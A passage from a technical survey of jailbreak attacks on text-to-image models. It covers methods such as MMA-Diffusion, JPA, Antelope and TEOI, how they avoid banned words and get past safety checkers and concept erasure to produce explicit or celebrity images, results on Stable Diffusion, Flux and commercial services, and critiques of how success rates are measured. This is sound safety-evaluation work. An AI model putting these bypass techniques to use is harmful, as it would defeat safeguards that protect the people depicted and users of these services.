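Yang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *MMA-Diffusion*, start from a plain description of the forbidden picture, which a filter would reject. Their program looks for a different prompt $\hat{P}$ whose embedding points in the same direction as that of the description $P$:

$$\max_{\hat{P}}\;\cos\left(f(P),f(\hat{P})\right).$$

Here $f$ is the text encoder. The target is the embedding of a complete sentence, so the attacker needs no concept direction and can specify the details of the scene. Yang, Gao and colleagues call their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 white-box, but this objective requires access only to the text encoder.

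The search begins with 20 random letters. For each position $i$ and vocabulary token $j$, $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the prompt has token $j$ at position $i$ and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the similarity with respect to $s_{ij}$ estimates how much putting token $j$ at position $i$ would raise the similarity. One backward pass through the encoder therefore ranks nearly a million possible choices.

The estimate is accurate only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one, so the program uses the ranking only to shortlist the 256 most promising tokens for each position. It then samples 512 prompts from the shortlisted tokens and runs each one through the encoder. The prompt with the highest actual similarity becomes the starting point for the next step. The program tests 256,000 prompts over 500 steps, which take about 380 seconds on one RTX 4090 GPU.

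The program excludes sensitive words by giving their tokens the worst possible gradient, which keeps them off the shortlist. The list of sensitive words for sexual content has about two dozen entries, and a second list covers themes such as violence and politics.

MMA-Diffusion also includes a separate attack on image editing. It makes tiny changes to the pixels of an uploaded picture, rather than to tokens, so that the safety checker accepts the edited result.

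### MMA-Diffusion's results

Yang, Gao and colleagues took 1,000 sexual captions from LAION-COCO, a large set of captioned web images. They kept only captions that triggered Stable Diffusion's safety checker and stopped triggering it once the listed words were deleted, so the remaining words alone could not explain an attack's success. The table gives success rates averaged over three image detectors. The human-written prompts come from I2P. QF-Attack could add only five characters to a caption with the listed words removed.

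| Model and images per prompt | Human-written | QF-Attack (greedy) | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, one image | 36.6% | 17.9% | 67.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, any of four | 61.3% | 36.9% | 83.4% |
| SDXL, one image | 5.3% | 0.8% | 44.8% |
| SDXL, any of four | 7.3% | 2.3% | 73.7% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium), one image | 16.4% | 9.4% | 53.4% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium), any of four | 33.4% | 22.7% | 76.7% |

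The QF-Attack rates for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are recalculated from the three detectors' results because the published averages do not match them. The gap between MMA-Diffusion and the human-written prompts is partly due to MMA-Diffusion's targets being explicit captions, whereas many I2P prompts only hint at nudity.

All of the MMA-Diffusion prompts were optimised on Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder, so the SDXL results measure transfer to another model. Yang, Gao and colleagues suggest that different text encoders learn similar spaces from similar data. However, one of SDXL's two encoders is the CLIP model that Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses, so these results only partly test transfer to an unfamiliar encoder. On an open reimplementation of DALL-E 2, only 4.9% of single images were successes, but 59.7% of prompts succeeded at least once in 25 attempts.

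Safe Latent Diffusion lowered the four-image rate by less than seven percentage points. Yang, Gao and colleagues say this is because the safeguard relies on a fixed set of sensitive words, most of which their prompts avoid. But the safeguard compares noise predictions rather than words, and the medium setting used here is one of its weaker ones. Ring-A-Bell also did well against that setting, without avoiding sensitive words.

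The strange-looking fragments in the prompts mattered little. The team had GPT-3.5 delete special characters and anything not in a dictionary, but keep real words, even crude ones. After this cleaning, 87% of the prompts still worked, so the recognisable words must have produced most of the effect.

In late 2023, the team also tested MMA-Diffusion on two commercial services, Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai. They used 30 target descriptions and made ten prompts for each. At least one of the ten worked for 83.33% of the descriptions on Midjourney and 90% on Leonardo.Ai. The published results for each theme imply that, on average, about 32% of individual prompts worked on Midjourney and about 72% on Leonardo.Ai.

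The results varied widely by theme. Midjourney accepted 11 of the 50 prompts for sexual content, and only two produced it. Leonardo.Ai accepted 32 of the same prompts, and 19 produced it. Both services accepted every prompt for a well-known person, but only about half produced the intended person. The prompts could not include these people's names, which were on the excluded list, and without a name the model often drew somebody associated with the target. There may be very few words that can stand in for a particular person's name, compared with the many related words available for an ordinary object.

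### The Jailbreaking Prompt Attack

JPA keeps the user's prompt and puts a few optimised tokens in front of it. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Prompt Attack*, first compute a concept direction, as Ring-A-Bell does, but from pairs of opposite words instead of pairs of sentences. They used ChatGPT to generate eight pairs for each concept, including "violent" and "peaceful", "cruel" and "kind", and "roar" and "whisper" for violence. The direction $r$ is the difference between the two words' embeddings, averaged over the pairs.

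Subtracting an opposite is different from subtracting a sentence that merely lacks the concept. "Violent" minus "peaceful" points towards violence and also away from peace, and "roar" minus "whisper" probably reflects loudness more than violence. The method also suits concepts that have opposites better than those that don't, such as a golf ball.

The target is the original prompt's embedding plus a multiple of this direction, $f(P)+\lambda r$. The program then looks for $k$ prefix tokens $v$ that bring the full prompt close to the target:

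$$\max_{v}\;\cos\left(f(v\oplus P),\,f(P)+\lambda r\right).$$

The symbol $\oplus$ joins the prefix to the prompt. In the main tests, $\lambda$ was 3 and the prefix had seven tokens.

Like UnlearnDiffAtk, JPA uses a soft assignment, in which each position holds a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary during the search. If $v_{ij}$ is the score of token $j$ at position $i$, and $E_j$ is that token's embedding, the encoder receives

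$$e_i=\sum_{j}\frac{\exp(v_{ij})}{\sum_h \exp(v_{ih})}\,E_j.$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. A small change in any score changes the mixture slightly, so gradient methods can adjust the scores. At the end, the program picks the highest-scoring token for each position.

Suppose the weights in the garden example are 0.5 for "golf ball", 0.3 for "dimple" and 0.2 for "tee". The mixture is then

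$$0.5\,(0,1)+0.3\,(0,0.5)+0.2\,(0.1,0.45)=(0.02,\,0.74).$$

Without gradient masking, the search would keep raising the weight of "golf ball". At every step, JPA replaces the gradients for listed words with a very large value that pushes their scores down. If the weight of "golf ball" falls to zero, the other weights rescale to 0.6 and 0.4, and the mixture becomes (0.04, 0.48). JPA then selects "dimple", at (0, 0.5). This differs slightly from the mixture, so JPA has some of the same projection loss as other methods that search with continuous vectors.

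The masking applies only to the prefix, so a keyword filter would still catch a listed word in the user's original prompt. This matters less for I2P prompts, which often look harmless, than for explicit descriptions like those MMA-Diffusion starts from.

### JPA's results and running time

Ma, Li and colleagues tested JPA on the 142 nudity prompts from the UnlearnDiffAtk study. The table shows success rates against five safeguards. They ran Ring-A-Bell with three combinations of settings for each prompt.

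| Prompt | ESD | Forget-Me-Not | SLD-Max | SLD-Medium | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.56% | 66.90% | 3.79% | 26.76% | 12.09% |
| Random characters | 38.03% | 96.47% | 48.59% | 75.35% | 33.33% |
| P4D | 45.86% | 97.74% | 50.61% | 75.71% | 36.43% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 51.00% | 96.48% | 56.34% | 76.76% | 38.02% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 53.30% | 94.21% | 57.57% | 87.65% | 56.97% |
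| JPA | 67.16% | 97.01% | 62.04% | 90.85% | 64.79% |

Random text accounts for much of the improvement. Against ESD, it raised the success rate by about 27 percentage points, nearly half of JPA's total gain. Against SLD-Max it produced about three quarters of the gain, and against Forget-Me-Not almost all of it. JPA's optimisation made the clearest difference against ESD and negative prompts.

The comparison with the two white-box attacks also depends on the set-up. The earlier UnlearnDiffAtk paper reported 76.05% against ESD on the same 142 prompts, well above the 51% here and higher than JPA's result. The unaltered prompts also scored about twice as high there, so the later tests were probably stricter overall.

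JPA took 6.72 minutes per prompt, while the reported times for the other attacks ranged from 26.29 minutes for UnlearnDiffAtk to 62.50 for Ring-A-Bell. JPA doesn't run an image model to calculate gradients, which should save time. But UnlearnDiffAtk's developers had already published the same 26.29-minute figure, so the attacks may not all have run on the same hardware. The comparison also leaves out MMA-Diffusion, which took 380 seconds, or about 6.3 minutes.

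Ma, Li and colleagues say that $\lambda$ gives precise control over how strongly the concept appears. Their pictures suggest some control, but the success rates against ESD show no clear trend as $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 6. The rates were, in order, 64.43%, 64.17%, 67.16%, 59.15%, 63.43% and 65.67%.

They also call the attack universal because it works with text encoders that were never trained on images. Replacing CLIP in the search reduced the success rate against ESD from 67.17% to 40.92% with BERT and 48.66% with T5. Random characters had achieved 38.03%, so the BERT search added less than three percentage points. Both searches also produced images further from the unprotected model's than random characters did, as measured by FID, a standard distance between two collections of images. These results support the narrower claim that JPA works well when the attacker's encoder resembles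 the target's.

The study shows example pictures for commercial services but no success rates. JPA did not need Ring-A-Bell's manual editing, although someone still had to ask ChatGPT for the word pairs. In the preprint of *Jailbreaking Prompt Attack*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that the attack weakened somewhat when the starting prompts were entirely safe, so the I2P prompts contributed to its success. The published version omits this limitation.

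### Adding a picture, and searching the model itself

Three related methods keep the word list but change the target or the search. MMP-Attack adds a picture of the wanted object to the objective. If $v$ is the embedding of the full prompt, the program maximises

$$\cos(v,v_{\text{image}})+\lambda\cos(v,v_{\text{text}}),$$

where $v_{\text{image}}$ comes from a reference picture and $v_{\text{text}}$ from a phrase such as "a photo of a car". The best value of $\lambda$ was 0.1, and giving the text more weight quickly reduced success.

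Yang, Bai and colleagues, who developed MMP-Attack, adapted MMA-Diffusion to their test with pairs of harmless objects. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, MMA-Diffusion succeeded in 43.2% of images and took about 12 minutes per pair, while MMP-Attack succeeded in 81.8% and took half as long. MMP-Attack's tokens optimised for version 1.4 still worked in 50.4% of images on version 2.1, which has a different CLIP encoder, compared with 86.4% for tokens optimised for version 2.1 itself.

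*Antelope* (Zhao, Chen and Gao, 2024) first replaces the explicit words in a prompt with harmless ones, then searches for a suffix of four or five tokens that restores the lost meaning. The objective again combines a text target with a reference picture. Once a candidate scores well enough, the program generates images from it and stops if they get past the filter.

Antelope saves time by stopping early. Zhao and colleagues report that it takes 56 seconds per nudity prompt, compared with 310 for MMP-Attack and 1,871 for MMA-Diffusion. Their time for MMA-Diffusion is about five times what its developers reported, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Antelope succeeded for 81.98% of nudity prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 70.87% for MMA-Diffusion, but did slightly worse against ESD (12.91% versus 15.02%). The researchers also acknowledge that Antelope's success rates are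 fairly low on unfamiliar online models.

Du, Liu and Zhou (2025) return to white-box access with TEOI, presented in *Misalignment Attack on Text-to-Image Models via Text Embedding Optimization and Inversion*. Like UnlearnDiffAtk, it fits tokens to a target picture using the image model's noise predictions. The attacker fixes some of the words, which can contradict the picture, and the program optimises the rest, projecting each optimised vector onto the nearest token in a vocabulary that excludes the listed words.

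The table gives the share of target pictures that each attack reproduced on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in at least one of four images. Each column corresponds to one of four public lists of offensive words.

| Target pictures and attack | LDNOOBW | LDNOOBWV2 | CMU | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes, MMA-Diffusion | 68% | 59% | 69% | 66% |
| Everyday scenes, TEOI | 87% | 72% | 85% | 81% |
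| Explicit pictures, MMA-Diffusion | 59% | 45% | 58% | 57% |
| Explicit pictures, TEOI | 76% | 59% | 76% | 74% |

An attack counted as successful if the generated image was similar enough to the target picture. This favours TEOI, because its search used the picture while MMA-Diffusion worked from an automatic caption. The choice of word list also mattered, since LDNOOBWV2 lowered every success rate by at least seven percentage points. A word list can therefore make the search harder even when the attacker knows every entry.

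### What excluding a list guarantees

Excluding a list of words from the search should produce a prompt that passes a filter for those words, but not necessarily any other check. In MMA-Diffusion's tests on open models, the excluded words were the same ones the filter looked for, so the search was built to pass that filter. But the search excludes tokens, while the filter checks words. Two permitted tokens, such as "gol" and "f", could still join to form a listed word, so the finished prompt also needs to be checked against the list.

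The lists have gaps. JPA's has fewer than 50 entries, and a few are misspelt as printed. One prompt that Ma, Li and colleagues present as a success contains an explicit anatomical term that a slightly longer list would have caught. Building a list automatically doesn't solve the problem. The list for "car" that Yang, Bai and colleagues derived from embeddings removed "dog", "phone" and "road" but not makes of car.

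Li and colleagues found that filters that judge meaning can still catch MMA-Diffusion prompts that avoid every listed word. In *Unveiling the Attribute Misbinding Threat in Identity-Preserving Models* (2025), only 4.40% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts got past a combined set of text filters. *Multimodal Prompt Decoupling Attack on the Safety Filters in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) found that 33% passed Midjourney's checks. The 2023 tests imply a pass rate of about 64% there, but they used different prompts, so the lower rate does not prove that Midjourney's filter improved.

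Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, tested five safety filters on 6,432 risky prompts in 14 categories and found that none recognised a broad range of them.

An attack prompt that passes every text filter still fails if the image model does not draw the forbidden content. Du and colleagues repeated their explicit-image test on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that its developers had fine-tuned for safety. With both attacks still avoiding the words on the LDNOOBW list, TEOI's success rate fell from 76% to 16% and MMA-Diffusion's from 59% to 12%.

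## What the reported success rates measure

Published success rates for P4D against ESD on nudity prompts range from 21% to 70%. The four studies in the table all took their prompts from I2P.

| Study | Prompts tested | Success without an attack | Success with P4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chin and colleagues (P4D) | 361 | 0% | 50.65% |
| Zhang and colleagues (UnlearnDiffAtk) | 142 | 20.42% | 69.71% |
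| The Ring-A-Bell study | 95 | 12.63% | 21.05% |
| Ma and colleagues (JPA) | 142 | 10.56% | 45.86% |

The first row shows zero because Chin and colleagues started with 854 prompts and kept only those that worked on the unprotected model but failed against ESD. In the UnlearnDiffAtk study, Zhang and colleagues kept all 142 prompts, including 29 that got past ESD unaltered, and counted those 29 towards every attack's success rate. Of the 113 prompts that ESD had stopped, P4D got 70 through (62%) and UnlearnDiffAtk got 79 through (70%).

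Zhang and colleagues' 62% is the closest counterpart to Chin and colleagues' 50.65%, but the two teams ran P4D differently. Chin and colleagues replaced the whole prompt with 16 new tokens, while Zhang and colleagues added five tokens before the original prompt. Even rates from a single study may not be comparable. Chin and colleagues tested negative prompts on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other safeguards on version 1.4, so the change of model may explain part of the difference in success rates.

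### Counting attempts

Suppose a prompt produces the forbidden content in a fraction $p$ of its images. If the images are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ contains it is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each image independently succeeds with probability $p=0.2$, a study that generates one image per prompt would report a success rate of 20%, while one that generates three and accepts any hit would report 49%. The Ring-A-Bell study generated one image per prompt, Chin and colleagues generated three, and Zhang and colleagues generated two in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*.

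A "union" score also adds attempts, because it counts a prompt as a success if any of several configurations worked. P4D's union scores were 66.58% against ESD and 52.66% against SLD-Max, but each of the simpler changes it was compared with had only one configuration. Combining two of them, random insertions and shuffled words, would give about 24% against ESD and 44% against SLD-Max if they succeeded independently. P4D would keep a large lead against ESD, but its lead against SLD-Max would shrink to about eight percentage points.

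Reported success rates also depend on how many queries an attack is allowed. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ran MMA-Diffusion, P4D and Ring-A-Bell with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. They attacked three versions of SD-Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion, each with a different safeguard against sexual content. At 100 queries, the success rate was zero for all three, so the safeguards appeared equally effective. At 10,000, it was 8% for ESD, 60% for TraSCE, which steers generation without retraining, and 65% for UCE. The rates were still rising, and the results of repeated runs varied more at larger budgets.

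### What a detector hit proves

A detector can miss forbidden content or flag a harmless image. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang and colleagues measured how often two detectors flagged images that people had confirmed as risky. Q16 flagged 94.8% of the terrifying images and 88.5% of the bloody ones, but only 10.5% of the sexually explicit ones. LAION's CLIP-based detector flagged 97.8% of the explicit images and 2.2% of the bloody ones. A study that used Q16 alone to detect nudity would therefore miss most of it.

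Zhang and colleagues give no false-alarm rates, which matter just as much. If a detector flags a fraction $s$ of the images that contain the concept and a fraction $f$ of those that don't, a true rate $p$ appears as

$$m=sp+f(1-p).$$

A rough illustration uses Q16's 88.5% for bloody images as $s$ and, as $f$, the 9% false-alarm rate that Schramowski and colleagues estimated under the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. A true success rate of 10% would then appear as 17%, making a strong safeguard look weaker than it is. A true rate of 80% would appear as 73%, making a weak safeguard look stronger.

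False alarms also become more likely as more images are generated per prompt. If each image had a 9% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, a harmless prompt would trigger at least one false alarm 25% of the time with three images and 98% of the time with 40. Images from the same prompt tend to look alike, so the real increase is probably smaller. Still, a study that counts an attack as successful when any of many images is flagged needs a detector with a much lower false alarm rate than a study that generates one image per prompt.

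The disagreement between two versions of NudeNet gives some idea of its error. Ring-A-Bell scored P4D's results against ESD with both versions, and the two success rates differed by about 45 percentage points, so the versions must have disagreed on at least that share of the images. Their different definitions of nudity explain part of the gap, but the gap is larger than most of the differences between attacks.

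A search guided by a detector's scores can find prompts whose images the detector wrongly flags. If the same detector is then used to measure the success rate, those errors count as successes. P4D and Ring-A-Bell largely avoid this problem, because P4D selects prompts by the similarity of their images to a reference picture and Ring-A-Bell compares only text embeddings. The risk is greater for BEAP, the attack in *Erased but Exploitable*, because its language model revises prompts using scores that include NudeNet's. The paper therefore uses a separate detector, OpenNSFW2, for the final count.

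### The 2026 re-test

In May 2026, the same team used OpenNSFW2 to compare BEAP with Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk on five erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They took the 200 I2P prompts with the highest recorded share of nudity and averaged the results over three runs. Two of the erasure methods, SPM and Receler, add small trained components to the image model. The strict columns count an image only if it also met minimum scores for visual quality and fidelity to the original prompt.

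| Model | Original prompt | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | Original, strict | Ring-A-Bell, strict | UnlearnDiffAtk, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 50% | – | – | 17% | – | – |
| UCE | 6% | 32% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| ESD | 46% | 55% | 61% | 17% | 0% | 32% |
| MACE | 12% | 2% | 22% | 2% | 0% | 10% |
| SPM | 46% | 60% | 68% | 15% | 0% | 22% |
| Receler | 26% | 61% | 70% | 9% | 0% | 20% |

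By this measure, ESD barely reduced the success rate of the original prompts, from 50% on the unprotected model to 46%. In the earlier studies, ESD had let through 11% to 20% of the prompts left after filtering by its developers' critics. The newer test used different prompts and a different detector, and either difference could explain the gap.

Ring-A-Bell raised the success rate from 26% to 61% on Receler but only from 46% to 55% on ESD. On MACE it lowered the rate from 12% to 2%. Ring-A-Bell discards the words of the original prompt, so it can replace a prompt that sometimes works with one that rarely does. UnlearnDiffAtk keeps the original prompt and adds tokens in front of it. It raised the rate on all five models.

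An image could contain nudity and still fail the strict criterion, which also required a quality score of 0.4 and a fidelity score of 0.3. Ring-A-Bell, which has zeros in the strict column, produced images with average scores between 0.35 and 0.38 for quality and between 0.13 and 0.17 for fidelity. Both scores matter to an attacker who wants a usable picture of a particular scene. They might not matter to one who wants any picture of the concept, and Ring-A-Bell was not designed to reproduce the original scene. Even the unprotected model met the criterion for only 17% of prompts. The criterion also favours BEAP, whose search used the same quality and fidelity scores.

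The zeros apply only to nudity. In a smaller test with 50 prompts that named a golf ball, Ring-A-Bell met the strict criterion for 48% of prompts on UCE and 2% on Receler. But UCE had barely erased golf balls, since the original prompts still produced them 88% of the time. Lu and colleagues had measured an average of 4.4% for UCE across three art styles and ten objects, including golf balls. Results for the same erasure method can evidently differ greatly between studies.

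### A surviving concept or a stronger request

An attack can succeed because the concept survived erasure, because the new prompt is a stronger cue for it than the old one, or for both reasons. The second explanation matters most for I2P, because many of its prompts refer to the forbidden content only indirectly.

In the re-test, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded for 60% to 70% of prompts on four of the five erased models. The unprotected model had produced nudity for only 50% of the original prompts. An attack that only undid the erasure should have succeeded about 50% of the time, so the added tokens probably also strengthened the request for nudity. The attack's repeated rounds of optimisation may also have raised the success rate. Running the attack prompts on the unprotected model would help to separate these effects, but the comparison does not include that test.

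Chin and colleagues ran P4D's successful prompts on the unprotected model. Of those found against ESD, 81.12% also produced nudity there, as one would expect if they clearly described it. The rate was 55.56% for prompts found against SLD-Max and 47.37% for those found against SLD-Strong. About half of the SLD prompts therefore worked with the safeguard on and failed with it off, which a stronger description of nudity can't explain. Safe Latent Diffusion changes the denoising process, so some of the successes may be chance changes in the image.

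Tests with random tokens and additional seeds help show whether an attack succeeded by chance. In the UnlearnDiffAtk study, repeated random additions alone achieved much of the attack's improvement against ESD. An attack should therefore get credit only for what it achieves beyond random changes with the same number of attempts.

Harmless objects make the comparison cleaner, because a prompt can name them and a standard image classifier can recognise them. In *Erased but Exploitable*, the unprotected model produced a golf ball for 98% of the prompts that named one, and Receler for none. BEAP's rewritten prompts brought the golf ball back in 92% of cases. The successful searches took about five rounds of ten images on average, so many individual images must have failed. Even so, Receler had left much of the model's ability to draw a golf ball intact. Ring-A-Bell succeeded for only 8% of the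 same prompts, so a tester who used it alone would have come close to concluding that Receler had removed that ability.

### Removal or redirection

Many erasure methods are designed to redirect a concept. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) describes a common type that trains the model's noise prediction for the erased concept to match its prediction for a neutral substitute, while holding other concepts steady. Such a method might teach a model to respond to "golf ball" as it would to "ball". This training doesn't require the model to lose the ability to draw a golf ball in response to some other input.

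Lu and colleagues tested whether a model could still generate the erased concept without changing the prompt. They added extra random noise after each denoising step, repeated this at several strengths, and kept the image with the highest CLIP similarity to the concept. The table compares the share of images recognised as the concept with the result for UnlearnDiffAtk's optimised tokens. Gradient ascent directly trains the model to make images of the concept less likely.

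| Erasure method | Optimised tokens | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 21.0% | 30.7% |
| ESD-u | 16.6% | 27.7% |
| RECE | 7.2% | 13.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| STEREO | 3.7% | 1.1% |

For both versions of ESD and for RECE, noise brought the concept back more often than optimised tokens did. The prompt stayed the same, so a stronger request cannot explain the difference. Choosing the best of several images raised these rates, but standard samplers that add ordinary random noise also brought the concept back in 13% to 21% of images from UCE and the two ESD models, compared with close to zero for the usual deterministic sampler.

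The pictures a model draws in place of an erased concept may also indicate whether erasure damaged the concept or only made the model avoid it. As Lu and colleagues strengthened the erasure, ESD produced increasingly varied pictures, similar to those the model draws without a prompt, while gradient ascent tended to settle on one neighbouring concept. Lu and colleagues interpret the first pattern as avoidance and the second as damage to the concept itself, but they acknowledge that a method which only avoids a concept can also settle on a consistent replacement.

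One of their tests gives weaker evidence than it appears to. They hid part of a picture of the erased concept and had each edited model fill in the gap. A classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the completed pictures, compared with 78% for the unedited model. But the classifier saw the whole picture, including the part that was never hidden. The model edited with gradient ascent scored 62% on this test and 0.6% when the prompt named the concept, so the visible part probably accounts for much of the score.

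Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, instead gave models edited with UCE and ESD a small amount of further training to see whether the erased concepts would return. They concluded that both methods have critical limitations and that developers need to change the model's internal representations more deeply. This test shows how easily someone with the weights could reverse the erasure. It is less conclusive about whether the concept remained in the model after editing, because further training can also teach a concept from scratch. Comparing the results with those from a model never trained on the concept would help distinguish recovery from new learning.

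The text-free search in TINA+ has a similar weakness, since an unrestricted version could make even an untrained network reproduce a target picture. Xiang and colleagues exclude such cases by checking the size of the latent at each step. If $z_0$ is the latent of the target picture, $D$ is the number of values in it, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is the share of the original signal's energy left at step $t$, the expected squared length of the noisy latent is

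$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z_t\rVert_2^2\right]=\bar{\alpha}_t\lVert z_0\rVert_2^2+(1-\bar{\alpha}_t)D.$$

For example, suppose $D$ is 16,384 and the clean latent has a squared length of 8,000. Halfway through, with $\bar{\alpha}_t=0.5$, the squared length should be about 12,200. In the untrained network, the squared length fell when it should have risen, while in Stable Diffusion it stayed fairly close to the expected curve. TINA+ penalises paths on which the squared length falls far below the curve. This excludes one kind of false recovery, but even if the latent has the right length at every step, much of the picture can still come from the starting noise that the search selected.

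Together, these tests are good evidence that UCE and ESD leave much of a concept intact. The evidence is weaker for gradient ascent and STEREO, both of which also made the model noticeably worse at drawing unrelated things.

A failed attack is harder to interpret, because a longer or different search might have succeeded. Mansi and colleagues try to replace the success rate with an upper limit on how often the concept can return. They start from the embedding $x_c$ of a prompt that names the concept and consider all embeddings within a distance $r$ of it along a chosen set of directions, the columns of a matrix $U$:

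$$S_r=\{x_c+U\alpha:\lVert\alpha\rVert_2\le r\}.$$

They then sample embeddings from this region, generate images, and calculate a limit $\hat{B}$ for the true probability $p$ that an image shows the concept:

$$\Pr\left(p\le\hat{B}+\epsilon\right)\ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a margin of error and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong. The calculation also allows for classifier errors. Across six erasure methods, the limits exceeded the usual attack success rates by 16.2% on average. Mansi and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial risks that attacks had missed, but some of the excess must come from the safety margins, since an upper limit is higher than an estimate even when the estimate is correct. The guarantee covers only the chosen region and the way they sample from it, so a string of tokens whose embedding lies elsewhere could still bring the concept back.

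## Image models with newer text encoders

Most of the success rates so far come from Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, which encode the prompt with a single CLIP encoder. Stable Diffusion 3 and Black Forest Labs' Flux add T5, a Google encoder trained only on text. T5 weakens one of the guides that attackers used with CLIP, but optimised tokens still affect these models.

### Transformer generators and T5

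Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 replace the U-Net with a transformer. Flux has no separate cross-attention layers. It puts the vectors for the text and the image patches together and computes attention over all of them at once. The output is different too. As *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) explains, these models predict a velocity, which gives the direction in which the noisy latent should move. During training, the noisy latent lies on a straight line between the clean latent $z_0$ and the noise $\epsilon$:

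$$z_t=(1-t)\,z_0+t\,\epsilon.$$

The velocity along this line is $\epsilon-z_0$. If the clean value at one point is 0.2 and the noise is 0.8, the noisy value at $t=0.25$ is 0.35, and the velocity is 0.6 at every $t$. An attack like UnlearnDiffAtk, which fits tokens to a target picture, needs only a new target:

$$\min_{c'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert(\epsilon-z_0)-v_\theta(z_t,c',t)\rVert_2^2\right].$$

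Here $v_\theta$ is the model's velocity prediction and $c'$ is again the trial prompt. An attacker who has the new generator's weights can therefore still use gradient attacks.

The change of encoder matters more. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, whereas T5 learned only from text, by turning one text into another. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also notes that each position in CLIP can use information only from earlier positions, while each position in T5 can use the whole prompt. In "a garden with a golf ball", CLIP's vector for "garden" is the same whatever follows it, but T5's can also reflect the golf ball. CLIP's restriction may be one reason UnlearnDiffAtk worked better on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its tokens at the front of the prompt than at the end.

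T5's output is also larger than CLIP's. It has up to 256 positions of 4,096 numbers each, or at most 1,048,576 numbers, which is about 18 times CLIP's 59,136 (77 × 768).

Flux still has the CLIP encoder from Stable Diffusion 1, but uses only one vector from it for the whole prompt. T5 supplies the vectors for individual tokens. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, found that optimising the CLIP embedding in Flux had a negligible effect on the picture. Stable Diffusion 3 has T5 and two versions of CLIP.

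### The nearest words to a concept

To find out why Ring-A-Bell did poorly on Flux, Jiang and colleagues computed the concept direction for nudity with CLIP and with T5, using the 50 prompt pairs that Ring-A-Bell's developers had published. They then found the five words in each encoder's vocabulary closest to that direction. CLIP's words all described nudity or partial undress, while T5's were "matter", "taking", "according", "leader" and "discipline".

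In *EraseAnything++*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for a single word. The three words in T5's vocabulary with embeddings closest to that of "nude" were "lean", "deer" and "girl". Both teams conclude that CLIP's embeddings capture the meaning of individual words, while T5's capture the meaning of sentences.

In the toy golf ball example, "dimple" and "tee" each help on their own, so a genetic algorithm can find them one at a time. If the effect of "dimple" depended on the rest of the sentence, adding it alone might not help, and the search would have the harder task of finding both words together.

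But Ring-A-Bell scores complete candidate prompts, which can work even when single words have odd neighbours. The lookup therefore suggests that the search is harder with T5, but doesn't prove that it fails. Jiang and colleagues don't say whether Ring-A-Bell searched with CLIP or T5 in their tests. If it used CLIP, it was optimising the part of the prompt embedding that has little influence on Flux.

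Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues fits the sentence-level explanation poorly. They scrambled the words of a prompt for a red car on a mountain highway, and Flux still drew the car, the colour and the highway. They take this as evidence that T5 represents the overall meaning, but it could equally mean that individual words still determine much of the picture. They show the effect for only one prompt.

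### Attack results on Flux

Jiang and colleagues tested the attacks on Flux.1 [dev], using 109 I2P prompts for nudity and 235 for violence. They evaluated the images with NudeNet and Q16. Besides familiar erasure methods, the table includes EAP, which uses adversarial training to protect unrelated concepts; ConceptPrune, which removes weights that respond to the concept; and EraseAnything, which was designed for Flux. It lists ESD at two strengths of the penalty $\eta$.

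| Model | Nudity: original | Nudity: Ring-A-Bell | Nudity: UnlearnDiffAtk | Violence: original | Violence: Ring-A-Bell | Violence: UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux, unerased | 44.04% | 40.36% | 100% | 65.53% | 75.74% | 87.23% |
| Ablating Concepts | 32.11% | 27.50% | 85.32% | 64.68% | 74.89% | 85.10% |
| ESD, strength 1 | 21.10% | 11.01% | 76.14% | 54.89% | 66.80% | 80.85% |
| ESD, strength 3 | 14.67% | 18.34% | 70.64% | 58.72% | 68.93% | 84.25% |
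| EraseAnything | 29.35% | 29.35% | 82.57% | 53.19% | 51.48% | 78.72% |
| EAP | 44.04% | 35.77% | 98.16% | 61.28% | 65.53% | 86.38% |
| ConceptPrune | 10.09% | 11.92% | 64.22% | 48.51% | 50.21% | 55.74% |
| MACE | 30.27% | 32.11% | 79.81% | 53.61% | 54.89% | 68.08% |

On unerased Flux, Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts succeeded slightly less often than the originals, in 44 cases compared with 48. The attack had sharply raised the success rate on unprotected Stable Diffusion. Ring-A-Bell's union score over three configurations was 65.14% on Flux, but this doesn't show that the attack helped, because three independent attempts with the original prompts would succeed at least once in about 82% of cases.

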